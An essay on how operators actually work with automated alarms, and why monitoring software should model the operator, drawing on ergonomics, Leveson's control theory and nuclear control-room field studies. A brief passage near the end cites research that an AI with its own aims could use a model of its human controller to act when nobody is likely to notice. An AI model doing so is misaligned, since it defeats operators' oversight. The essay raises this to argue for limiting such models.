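# How operators really work with automated monitoring, and how to model it

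## Work as imagined, work as done and the operator who supervises automation

Writers in ergonomics, the study of people at work and of the equipment and rules they work with, distinguish the work that designers and managers expect (*work as imagined*) from the work that people carry out (*work as done*). The distinction matters for automated monitoring, which is software, including AI, that tracks a process and raises, ranks, filters or withholds alerts for an operator. Designers of such software have to assume what the operator will do with an alert, and they may be wrong.

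In a hypothetical chemical plant, the written procedure for a low-flow alarm on a pump requires the operator to acknowledge the alarm, send a colleague to inspect the pump and log the result. But the operators have learned that the alarm sounds almost every time the pump starts from cold and clears within a minute, so they acknowledge it, watch the flow reading and send somebody only if it stays low. This usually saves a pointless walk. However, an engineer who reads the alarm log will see a prompt acknowledgement every time and may well conclude that somebody inspected the pump.

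*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells a case that Cook and Woods documented in 1996. Anaesthetic teams had new technology for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine takes over from the heart and lungs. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they had to build a usable display before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, assigned the channels to a fixed-scale window and called that window to the screen. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen, although the equipment never produced it without this preparation. The preparation was a workaround, a departure from the prescribed way of working that gets the job done despite an obstacle.

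### Four varieties of work

Steven Shorrock, a human factors psychologist at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, divides work more finely, into four kinds. Work as imagined is what designers, managers or others believe operators do or will do. Work as prescribed is the version in the procedures, rules, training and interface logic. Work as disclosed is what operators say they do when asked. Work as done is what they actually do under the conditions of the shift.

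All four appear in a case that the surgeon Craig McIlhenny described in *More views from elsewhere* (2017), a collection of clinicians' accounts in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, HindSight. An operating theatre that uses a laser must have a written protection policy. A laser protection supervisor from a distant site usually writes it when the laser is new, without knowing local practice, and nobody updates it. Where the policy is impractical, the theatre team works around it. When the supervisor visits, the team says that everyone follows the rules exactly, so the supervisor's picture of the work doesn't change. After an incident, though, the team has to answer for breaking the defunct policy.

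Hardly anyone has direct access to work as done. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, points out that almost every attempt to understand or change work relies on stand-ins for the activity itself. The obvious one is the operators' own account. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, gives several reasons why such accounts can go wrong, including fear of the consequences and difficulty in communicating technical detail. Daniellou, Boissières and Simard (2011), in *Human and organizational factors of safety*, compare this difficulty to explaining over the telephone how to tie a shoelace. A furnace operator may recognise the right temperature by a shade of orange and a movement of the air, but be unable to describe either.

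Observation gives a more accurate picture than interviews of what people do, but reveals less about why they do it. The prescribed version of the work is needed to identify departures from it, though it may do little to guide people. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, told HindSight that 28% of his organisation's 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines were out of date. People had opened nearly 19% of them fewer than five times, including the times their own authors opened them. These figures come from one organisation and do not show how its staff work, but a document that nobody opens is unlikely to influence their work.

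Shorrock (2024), in *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes*, expands the earlier scheme to ten varieties of work, including work as measured and work as simulated. An alarm log would be an example of measured work and a simulator session an example of simulated work, and either can differ from what operators do on a real shift.

### Task and activity

French researchers drew the distinction decades before it had an English name. Around the time of the Second World War, a researcher named Pacaud was studying how to rate and validate tests at the French national railway company's psychotechnics laboratory, which led her to observe work in the field. François Daniellou describes this in a 2005 history of French-speaking ergonomics. Extracts appear on For Work / Against Work's *Theme* page for the subject.

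In 1955 André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge published *L'analyse du travail*, which Daniellou treats as the foundation of the French-speaking tradition. In the introduction, Ombredane tells the analyst to look at "the What and the How". The What is the requirements that the task imposes, and the How is the attitude and the sequence of operations with which the people observed really meet them. The book does not use the modern terms for this distinction.

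Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023), in *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, trace the terms "work as imagined" and "work as done" partly to Leplat and Hoc, who wrote in 1983 of *task* and *activity*. The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. A task is a requirement, whereas work as imagined is a belief, which may be about a task that no longer exists. Activity also includes more than observable behaviour. Daniellou and colleagues define it as a person's use of body and intelligence to reach successive goals in specific conditions, including perception, memory and reasoning. In the pump example, the log records a button press but not the decision to wait a minute.

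Even in France, the concept of activity is less settled than this suggests. In *Disputes sur l'ergonomie de la tâche et de l'activité*, Hubault and Bourgeois argue that the apparent consensus about what "activity" means is a pretence that hides disagreement over the ergonomist's role. Abroad, the concept met what Daniellou calls "irritated curiosity", partly because French-speaking ergonomists had published too little of use in English. Ethnographers reached a similar position separately. *Images of Work* (1998) contrasts observable practice with the way people in positions of responsibility talk about it.

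The English terms spread with resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how organisations cope with disturbances, including unforeseen ones. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) traces the idea to Ombredane and Faverge and says it was revived in the school's first discussions. Hollnagel also devised FRAM, a method for modelling work as linked functions.

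### Why a gap always exists

People who write instructions make assumptions about the conditions in which others will carry them out. Hollnagel calls these assumed conditions the "World-as-Imagined" and argues that they match the real world only where a firm can afford to control conditions very tightly, as in chip production or pharmaceuticals. Elsewhere, two supposedly identical valves may respond differently, a bolt may stick, or, in an example from Daniellou and colleagues, a viper may have nested in an electrical cabinet.

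Longer procedures do not solve this. Two faults may each have a procedure but have none for when they occur together, and nobody can write a procedure for every combination. Goals also conflict. Hospital guidelines require staff to prepare an intravenous injection immediately before giving it, but a pharmacist told HindSight that staff under pressure prepare doses in advance to save time. Operators who only followed their instructions would be working to rule, which is a form of industrial action because it disrupts the system.

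People who plan their own day quickly notice when it goes differently and adjust the plan or the work. Hollnagel contrasts this with imagining other people's work at another time and place, where such feedback is missing. Designers of alarm systems are nearly always at this distance from the work, which makes their position harder than the operator's.

The designer's picture then becomes fixed in the software. Hollnagel and Dekker explain this using the textbook definition of a finite automaton, A = (We, O, S, λ, δ), where We is the set of inputs the machine recognises, O the set of outputs and S the set of internal states. The rule λ: S × We → S determines the next state, and δ determines the next output. Both rules apply only to inputs in We. If the operator does something outside that set, the machine may do nothing or fall back to a default state. If it registers the action as a different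 input, it may enter a state that nobody anticipated. The design therefore works only as long as the operator also behaves like a finite automaton, responding in one of the ways the designer listed. The pump operators use the acknowledge button to mean "heard it, waiting to see" because that meaning is not on the list and the interface has no closer option.

A departure from procedure is not necessarily an error. Daniellou and colleagues use *error* for something unintentional and *violation* for a deliberate breach, which need not be blameworthy. For example, a driver sometimes has to cross a solid white line to get past roadworks. Their reasons for departing from a procedure include unclear wording, a poor fit with the situation, professional knowledge of a better way, and extra work that the operator considers unjustified. In the last case, the operator's judgement could easily be wrong.

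### Is variability an asset or a hazard?

Hollnagel and Dekker go beyond excusing departures from the rules. They criticize the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, which they trace to the early comparison of people with machines. They reason that designers know future working conditions only imprecisely, so every design leaves gaps, which operators fill by adjusting what they do. Most systems function because of those adjustments. A designer who suppresses variability removes what was compensating for the gaps, and may create a need for even more variability. They call variability "an indispensable asset" and cite evidence that departing from the rules can be safer, particularly in non-standard situations.

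The bypass monitors are good evidence that some variability is necessary, since without the improvised set-up the teams could not have followed the patient's blood pressure. But this doesn't show that a given habit is safe. Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, described in HindSight a habit that seems only to do harm. During resuscitation, practitioners almost always push too much air or oxygen into the patient's lungs. They know that this is bad for patients, but they do not intend it or notice that they are doing it. The habit is not an adaptation to the conditions, and training and guidelines have not removed it. Other habits are adaptations that help the person who makes them but make work harder for others. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a worker who copes with a shortage in a way that increases the pressure on people later in the process.

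The more serious worry is drift, which Daniellou and colleagues describe as a plant moving away from the conditions that its original risk assessment covered. Components age, experienced staff leave, production targets rise and added procedures take up time. Unofficial adjustments become more frequent, and because nothing goes wrong, people tolerate situations that would once have made them stop production. The management indicators may all stay green, and audits may not reveal the drift either. Ben Cook and Ryan Cooper, whom Shorrock quotes in a set of slides, say that audits routinely miss well-intended shortcuts and that major failures may be associated with the gap between work as imagined and work as done.

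Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability must stay "within acceptable limits", but they want to keep it there by understanding what shapes the work, not by tightening constraints. Their case seems weak here because, according to Daniellou and colleagues, people can locate the limits of safe operation precisely only after crossing them. If so, a long run of successful departures from procedure is little evidence of how much margin remains.

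Statistics are of limited help here. Daniellou and colleagues report research in high-risk companies that found safety correlated with compliance, but much more strongly with operators' safety initiatives. Many of those initiatives, such as reporting a risk or halting a doubtful system, break no rule, and safer companies may simply leave more room for initiative.

Judging departures by their results is no better. Alistair Hellewell, an anaesthetist, told HindSight about emergencies in which practitioners cut short the standard steps to save a bleeding patient. They may face a reprimand if the patient does badly, but often nobody records the departure if the patient does well. It is more useful to ask what a departure relies on. The pump habit is tolerable when someone actually watches the flow reading for that minute, but not when the same person is handling three other alarms.

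### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Under supervisory control, automation controls a process, such as running a plant or flying an aircraft, while a person watches it and steps in when necessary. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the person's job is harder than it can look. The paper defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, but leaves operators the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These include checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

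People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm system, but then someone has to notice when it fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a poor remedy, because they can copy down figures without taking them in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, so that the trend is not apparent until it is beyond control.

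Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may set it oscillating, and will find it hard to tell a fault in the plant from the effect of a clumsy correction. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time. Because frequent alarms at least keep people in practice, Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which need intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

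She also knew of one automated plant whose operators took manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop them. Anyone working from the design documents would have assumed the plant ran automatically all night. This is a single anecdote, and the paper reasons from earlier studies without measuring how common the problems it describes are. Still, the paper gives designers specific things to check, such as how much time an operator has to understand the plant before acting.

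### Who watches whom

In such a system, the person and the automation monitor each other. The main obstacle to the person's monitoring is speed. A computer that applies fully specified rules decides faster than a human, and on more dimensions, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that a computer whose decisions need human checking should use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

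The automation also monitors the process, and sometimes the operator. An interlock that blocks a dangerous action needs to detect only that action. Software that steps in when the operator is overloaded needs some estimate of the operator's workload, so it needs a model of the operator as well as a model of the plant, called the process model. The pump software has no workload estimate or operator model and registers only a button press. If it counts the press as an inspection and moves the alarm down the list, the pump may go unchecked, because the operator may be busy elsewhere and expecting the alarm to return if the flow stays low.

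## The argument for modelling the process, the AI and the operator

The pump software cannot detect whether an operator has dealt with an alarm or only silenced it. The argument for giving it a way to do so starts from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system in a desired state. In this field, a *controller* is any person or machine that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The *controlled process* is the plant, vehicle, patient or other system whose state the controller has to keep safe.

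### Four conditions for control

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book on system safety, gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal. It must be able to affect the process's state (the action condition) and to find out what that state is (the observability condition). It must also be, or contain, a model of the process (the model condition).

A thermostat meets all four conditions. Its goal is the set temperature, it acts through a heater, and it has a temperature sensor. Its process model is little more than the current temperature, the setting and a rule about what heating does. Air traffic control needs a far larger model, but one with the same kinds of information: how the variables should relate to one another, what their values are now, and how the process can change from one state to another. This model is part of the software when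 the controller is a machine, and a mental model when the controller is a person.

Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that software needs a process model even if it only gives advice and sends no commands to the plant. A decision aid still controls the process indirectly, through the person who acts on its information, and its errors can cause accidents.

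Designers also have to decide where the process ends. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the process model should have covered what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. The designers could then have written constraints to prevent that harm. Officials might not have respected such constraints, but designers can't write them for effects that the model leaves out.

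### How a process model goes wrong

Many accidents happen even though every component works as specified. Leveson attributes most of these to a mismatch between a controller's model of the process and the process itself.

Sometimes the model is wrong from the start. Designers form their model before the plant exists, and they work with averages. They may assume an average closing time for a valve, but real closing times vary with materials and manufacture. Procedures and training come from the designers' model, so new operators inherit its errors and have to correct them from experience. A sound model can also go out of date. Engineers analysed the hazards of pacemakers on the assumption that the patient would be an adult, lying quietly in the doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to use the devices in children.

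Missing or misleading feedback has a similar effect. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island's nuclear accident, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had when it had not. The indication depended on whether power reached the valve, not on the valve's position. The operators' model was a reasonable inference from what they could see.

A controller can also receive a signal but update its model wrongly. The software on the Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines too early. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the attitude control software processed an error message as flight data and sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

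Finally, a controller that ignores time lags has a slightly out-of-date model of the process. An actuator may not respond at once, the process may take time to react, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals. For example, TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft, has to estimate the other aircraft's position from slightly old measurements, and its designers have to allow for the time pilots take to respond.

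These accidents illustrate the four kinds of flaw but don't show how common each is. An investigator working backwards could also probably find a mismatched model in most accidents, because the idea is so broad. The idea is more useful as a list of things to check in a design. Leveson asks only that a model be complete enough that using it violates no safety constraint.

### The operator's model of the automation

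An operator who supervises automation needs a model of the plant and a second model of what the automation is doing and will do next. Either model can be wrong on its own. Leveson mentions pilots who believed that the aircraft was holding a speed when the computer had changed to a different descent mode. They could have acted wrongly even with a perfect understanding of the aircraft.

On the flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the approach chart identified a radio beacon called Rozo by the letter R. When the pilot typed R into the flight computer, the computer selected another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists several explanations that fit these events, including a missed check by the crew, inadequate training and the mismatch between chart and computer. The pilots' model of the automation therefore explains only part of the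 accident, but a designer could have corrected the mismatch before the flight.

AI makes the second model harder to maintain. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list ways a person's model of an AI can fail. The person may overestimate the AI's abilities and rely on it for a task it cannot do, or underestimate them and provide safeguards that are too weak. The AI may change after an update, or its surroundings may drift from its training conditions without anyone noticing. The list comes from reasoning about a simple control system and was tried mainly on a hypothetical AI agent that flags possible bomb threats in chat messages, so it does not show how often real operators make these mistakes.

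Section 8.5 of Leveson's book draws two practical conclusions about supervision. Designers have to make the automation's behaviour learnable, because needless complexity and inconsistency lead to human error. They also have to give the operator information straight from the sensors. Otherwise the operator sees the process only through the automation and cannot detect when the automation's information about the plant is wrong. For example, if an adviser is holding back a high-level alarm, a level gauge that does not depend on the adviser may be the operator's only sign of trouble.

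Older equipment often provided this without anyone planning it. Leveson repeats Cook's observation that the needle of a gauge in a train cab flickered with small changes in pressure as the engine valves opened and closed. The flicker showed the driver that the valves were working, the gauge was connected and the needle was free to move. A digital display of the same pressure may stay steady whether or not the sensor is working. The designer has to anticipate what else the operator will need to know, and is unlikely to do so for a situation they did not foresee.

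Another difference between the two controllers is that people change their control algorithm as they learn, while most automation follows a fixed one until somebody updates it. The control algorithm is the rule that turns a controller's model and feedback into actions. Leveson uses Thomas's example of driving. A cruise control might be designed to set the throttle in proportion to the gap between the actual and desired speed, but a human driver handles the same car differently on ice, when late, or after a month of getting used to it. People also experiment, for example by trying the brakes of a rental car before joining a highway.

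So a description of how operators handle an alarm in their first week may be wrong a year later. In the MIT thesis *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*, Hatanaka reports advice from Kantowitz and Campbell that the operator's model, the designer's model and the system's actual behaviour should match. This is sensible, but a match at commissioning will not last without further work, because operators keep learning and the plant ages.

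### Why the monitor needs a model of the operator

Leveson comes close to asking for an operator model. The 2004 paper says that an automated controller sometimes needs a model of its interface to the human, because the displays and alarms keep the automation's and the human's models consistent. The book describes the pilot as the main actuator of TCAS, who may or may not respond.

The next step extends Leveson's text. Automated monitoring that can raise an alarm but cannot close a valve affects the process only through the operator. In control terms, it controls the operator and the process together, so the model condition applies to both. An *operator model* represents what the operator knows, is doing and is likely to do next, and how long that will take.

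The same conclusion follows from looking at the alerts themselves. Let the whole situation be a joint state

s = (p, a, o)

where p is the state of the process, a is the state of the AI and o is the state of the operator. The AI's state includes which alarms it has shown, held back or moved down the list, and the operator's state includes what the operator has noticed and is busy with. A conventional alarm uses only the process, so its output is some function f(p). Now take two situations, (p, a₁, o₁) and (p, a₂, o₂), with the same process state. The alarm must behave identically in both. If one calls for an alert and the other does not, f(p) is wrong at least once, however accurately it measures p. More sensors on the plant will not help.

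Suppose the flow through the pump has been low for 40 seconds. In one case, the alarm is still at the top of the list and the operator is watching the flow reading, so another alert would only be a distraction. In the other, the software has misread the acknowledgement and moved the alarm down, and the operator is relying on it to come back. The flow is the same in both cases, but the operator needs another alert only in the second.

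Each controller in the second case relies on the other. Leveson cites a similar problem that Leplat found at an iron and steel plant, where a signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace had stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it.

The argument does depend on the best alert really being different in the two cases. If unnecessary alerts cost nothing, the software could alert every time and ignore the operator's state. Let q be the probability that nobody is dealing with the fault, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of an unnecessary alert. Assuming that an alert always gets the fault fixed, it is worth giving when

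qL > (1 − q)c, or q > c/(c + L).

If the loss is ten times the cost of an unnecessary alert, the software should stay silent only when q is below about 9%. If it is a thousand times the cost, q has to be below about 0.1%, and a button press is far too little evidence for that. An operator model therefore has to be extremely good before it can justify silence about a serious hazard. It can more easily justify an earlier, repeated or more prominent alert, because a mistake there does less harm. The cost c is hard to estimate, though, because each false alarm also affects how quickly people respond to later alarms.

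Proposals for software that monitors both the operator and the machine go back at least two decades. Söffker (2004), in *System-Theoretic Understanding of MMI*, proposed representing their interaction as a sequence of situations and actions. The software would compare this sequence with known patterns of human error, such as repeating a familiar action after the situation has changed. Söffker considered the modules for describing situations, actions and sequences feasible with existing methods, but those for learning and higher cognitive functions were unsolved. The method had been used only offline, for instance to analyse operators at a German railway control centre.

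Söffker's scheme also requires knowledge of at least part of the task's logic. If the software takes that logic from the written procedure, it may classify a sensible workaround as an error. The pump operators' minute of waiting would look like a missing step unless the description of the situation included the pump's recent cold start.

### A worked example: the overflowing tank

Even a very simple operator model can change a design. In this invented example, a tank overflows 20 minutes after a fault unless somebody closes its inlet valve, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. The latest safe time for the alarm is

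alarm time = 20 − valve time − response time

where the response time runs from the alarm to the operator's command to close the valve. If an AI adviser holds alarms back while it decides how to rank them, the system has to detect the fault earlier by the length of the hold.

| Case | Response time | Valve time | Adviser's hold | Latest alarm | Latest detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's assumption | 5 min | 2 min | none | minute 13 | minute 13 |
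| Observed 95th percentile | 14 min | 2 min | none | minute 4 | minute 4 |
| The same, with an adviser | 14 min | 2 min | 3 min | minute 4 | minute 1 |
| The same, with a worn valve | 14 min | 4 min | 3 min | minute 2 | minute −1 |

The designer assumed a response of 5 minutes, so the alarm can sound as late as minute 13. But suppose simulator trials or operating records show a 95th percentile of 14 minutes, meaning 95% of responses take no longer. If the alarm sounds at minute 13, an operator who takes 14 minutes gives the command at minute 27. The valve closes at minute 29, when the tank has been overflowing for 9 minutes. To allow for a 14-minute response, the alarm must sound by minute 4. If the adviser holds the alarm for 3 minutes, the system must detect the fault by minute 1.

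In the last row, wear has doubled the valve's closing time, and the system would have to detect the fault a minute before it happened. No alarm setting can do that, so the designer has to remove the hold, repair the valve, make it close automatically or find some other way to gain time.

Choosing the 95th percentile is a decision about risk, because up to 5% of responses will still be too slow. With 20 such faults a year, there could be about one overflow a year. An alarm alone is rarely enough protection when an overflow would be dangerous.

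The designer also cannot treat the 14 minutes as a constant, because the response times would have been measured under the old alarm. By minute 4 the level may have barely left its normal range, so an alarm set that early will probably give more false alarms. Operators who learn that most of these clear without action may start to wait, as the pump operators did. If the 95th percentile response time rose to 18 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at the instant of the fault.

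The adviser might hold alarms back mainly when the operator is busy, which is also when the operator responds most slowly. The longest holds would then coincide with the slowest responses. A designer who added an average hold to an average response time would miss this.

A single percentile also combines different situations. Imagine that operators take 3 minutes when they already have the tank's display open and up to 14 when they are working elsewhere. At the same tank level, the alarm could wait until minute 15 in the first situation but has to sound by minute 4 in the second. The best alarm time therefore depends on the joint state of the tank and the operator. But an open display does not prove that anyone is looking at it, so a cautious designer would keep the alarm at minute 4 until there was good evidence that an open display reliably indicates attention.

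### The good regulator theorem

Leveson's 2004 paper supports the model condition with a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). The theorem is narrower than the title, so it doesn't settle whether a monitor needs a model.

In the theorem, the system is in some state s, the regulator chooses a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(s, r). *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a thermostat as its example, where the post treats the random changes in outside temperature as the system and the thermostat as the regulator. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

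H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes less predictable. The best regulator is the one with the lowest entropy.

Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes uses a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Always producing whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses used in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Varying them at random achieves nothing, so a simpler regulator can use only one. It follows a fixed rule r = h(s), with one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

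This is a weak sense of "model". The rule may give the same response to many different states, as a tank alarm with two settings does for every possible level. It also need not contain anything that an engineer would recognise as a representation of the tank. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023), a critique reposted from the AI Alignment Forum, says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" the writer has seen on a mathematics paper. On this account, Conant and Ashby proved that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it, though it need not do so internally. The critique then offers a modified theorem, with conditions under which a regulator must actually build a model.

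Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a low-entropy outcome is predictable but may be bad. A regulator that made the tank overflow every time would have an entropy of zero and count as perfect. A safety engineer therefore has to specify separately, in the goal condition, which outcomes are acceptable.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They take this as a sign that the 1970 theorem does not extend easily beyond its restricted setting. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from its senses. This model is partly the observer's way of describing the agent, so the result does not imply that a designer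 should install one.

The criticisms undermine the theorem as a proof that monitoring software must contain an explicit operator model. They do not affect the joint-state argument, which concerns only what the software does. If the right alert depends on the operator's state, the software's output has to vary with that state or with some sign of it. A rule such as "repeat the alarm if nobody has opened the tank display within two minutes" does this without simulating a person. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the true state. Monitoring software has only signs of the operator's state, such as button presses and open displays, so in practice the observability condition may be harder to satisfy than the model condition.

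### Objections to modelling the operator

People are hard to predict, so an operator model will sometimes be wrong, but leaving it out of the software still leaves assumptions about the operator in the design. The tank alarm at minute 13 depended on a response time of 5 minutes, which nobody had checked. Writing the assumption down at least lets somebody test it. Leveson recommends auditing the assumptions behind a hazard analysis while the system is in operation. In her example of a warning light beside a door, an auditor would check whether operators know what the light means, whether they have found ways around it over time, and whether anything is blocking it from view. An audit could check the response time of 14 minutes in the same way.

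The objection is stronger against ambitious models, because an estimate of what the operator currently believes about the tank is mostly inference, whereas people can measure a distribution of response times. The sensible course is to start with the crudest model that changes the decision, and to be much more reluctant to use a model to withhold alerts than to add them.

There is good evidence that extra safety software can itself cause trouble. Leveson describes flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that had two versions of its computer-based control system to protect against software errors. Every software problem in the tests came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. One aircraft cannot show how often this happens, but it could plausibly happen wherever designers add a complicated layer to supervise a simple one.

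This objection affects where the operator model should go. Designers can use the model to choose the alarm time without otherwise changing the software. Moving the tank alarm from minute 13 to minute 4, for example, changes one number. Running the model inside the software also makes the alerts harder to learn. The same tank level would sometimes trigger an alarm and sometimes not, depending on the software's estimate of the operator, and the operator might take silence to mean that the level was normal. The operator would then need to understand the software's model of the operator. Running the model inside the software seems worthwhile only where the right alert varies often and by a lot, and where the display clearly shows that the software has withheld something.

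Barrett and colleagues list an AI's model of its human controller among the features that can contribute to a loss of control. An AI with its own aims could use such a model to act when nobody was likely to notice. Their analysis shows only that this is possible, but it is still a reason to limit what an operator model records and to keep the operator's direct sensor readings out of the AI's reach.

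The last objection is that if an operator needs a monitor, and the monitor can fail, then the monitor needs another monitor, and so on. This objection rests partly on confusing modelling with monitoring. The model condition requires a controller to have a model of whatever it controls, but does not require another controller to supervise it. The operator and the software can also check each other, as they do under supervisory control. But their checks are not independent if both rely on the same faulty level sensor, and Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system fails still needs an answer.

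Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI Systems*, suggests a way to avoid using one learned model to monitor another. People write down what they expect of the AI's output in a particular context, and a separate system compares the output with these rules and flags any departure. A person can read the rules, which is not generally true of a second model trained on data. Onnes proposes a framework and leaves open how to represent the expectations and make the comparison. As with any prescription, the people who write the rules may also be imagining work that nobody does.

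In practice, designers can stop the chain at a device simple enough to test directly. For the tank, this could be a float switch that closes the inlet valve at a set level. The switch needs no operator model because it works without the adviser or the operator. Somebody still has to test it, and managers should check that the tests take place rather than assume it.

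## Field observation of operators at work

Researchers have spent long periods in control rooms and hospital wards watching people use monitoring systems, because operators' own accounts are not enough to build an operator model.

### Monitoring a nuclear plant on an ordinary day

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns went to two Canadian nuclear power plants to see what operators did during normal operation. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes one control room as older and almost entirely analogue and hard-wired, and the other as newer, with slightly more computer technology. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the team observed and interviewed 27 operators for a total of over 200 hours. If normal operation were quiet and the operator's main difficulty were staying alert, the vigilance studies that Bainbridge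 cited would apply directly, and software, whose performance doesn't decline with boredom, would be an obvious remedy.

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant Than Meets the Eye* (2000) is the fullest account by Roth and colleagues. They concluded that operators work against a noisy background and rarely have to spot a faint abnormal sign against a steady one. Some instruments are faulty or under maintenance, some alarms are on for known reasons, and readings move when nothing is wrong. The hard part is deciding which changes to follow up. Roth therefore calls monitoring a problem-solving activity rather than a vigilance task.

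Operators at both plants adapted the interface to make this easier. They removed or reduced meaningless changes, made important information stand out, and created information that the designers had not provided. For example, an operator who wanted to watch one of a row of identical strip-chart recorders more closely would leave its door open. Operators also changed set-points and alarm levels. Somebody filling a tank could move an alarm limit to just below the intended level, so that the alarm went off when the tank was nearly full. Roth calls this "finishing the design". The anaesthetic teams in Cook and Woods's study did something similar when they had to build their own blood pressure display.

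The team's model of monitoring emphasizes what the team calls knowledge-driven monitoring. Operators often check a reading because of something they know, such as a test in progress or a recent repair, rather than because something on the panel caught their attention. Monitoring software that uses only panel data lacks this knowledge, so it may rank a changing reading highly when the whole crew expects the change, and ignore a steady reading that should have changed.

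The altered alarm limits are a particular problem for such software. An operator might move one limit to silence a nuisance alarm and another to create a reminder, and both records would show only a new number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Site Visit #1* describes a plant outside the United States that handled this better. If a reading was oscillating across an alarm limit, operators could raise the limit, but only with the shift supervisor's approval and after completing a record of the change. An engineer or a program could learn from that record why the alarm had gone quiet. The information comes from interviews, so it establishes the rule but not how closely people followed it.

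### A more automated control room

The observations at the two Canadian plants did not show whether computer displays would make these habits unnecessary. The researchers then observed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a modern plant with more automation and more computer-based displays. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, report that these operators used largely the same strategies as those in the older control rooms but mostly carried them out through different behaviour.

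*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, which draws on the same fieldwork, explains the difference in terms of degrees of freedom, meaning the number of ways the interface can be arranged. A hard-wired panel has few because each gauge stays where the designer put it and shows one thing, so operators have to add possibilities, for instance by leaving a recorder door open. Computer-based control rooms have too many, and most of the plant's information is out of sight at any moment, so operators have to choose a small set of displays that suits the situation. They therefore need to know more about the interface itself.

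The plant described in NRC's *Site Visit #1* had more than 1,100 displays. A senior operator said that most experienced operators had a preferred set, which they called up at the start of the shift and usually left on the screens until they needed something else. The estimate was 20 to 25 display changes in a normal 11-hour period, about one every half hour, and 50 or 60 on a busy shift. Operators generally preferred to walk to a screen with the right dedicated button, because using the light pen took extra steps and the pen sometimes misfired.

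In the tank example, an open display was a possible sign that the operator was paying attention. It is a very weak sign if operators set up their displays at the start of the shift and leave them. Opening a display just after an alarm is better evidence, but an operator who already has the right display on the screen does not need to open it. Software that relied on clicks would count that operator as inattentive.

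The other main finding of *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* was that operators actively regulate their workload to keep it manageable. At the plant the NRC visited, operators would prepare for a small change in reactor power by calling up the trend displays and adjusting the ranges to fit the lower values they expected. When many alarms came in, they tended to switch to other alarm displays from the chronological list, which needed scrolling and did not group alarms by function or severity.

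A designer who measures workload during a shift therefore measures what is left after the operator has managed it. A moderate figure may mean that the operator had little to do, prepared well, or put off checks that can wait. There is clearly room for another stream of alerts only if the operator had little to do.

### Shutdown and start-up in Brazil

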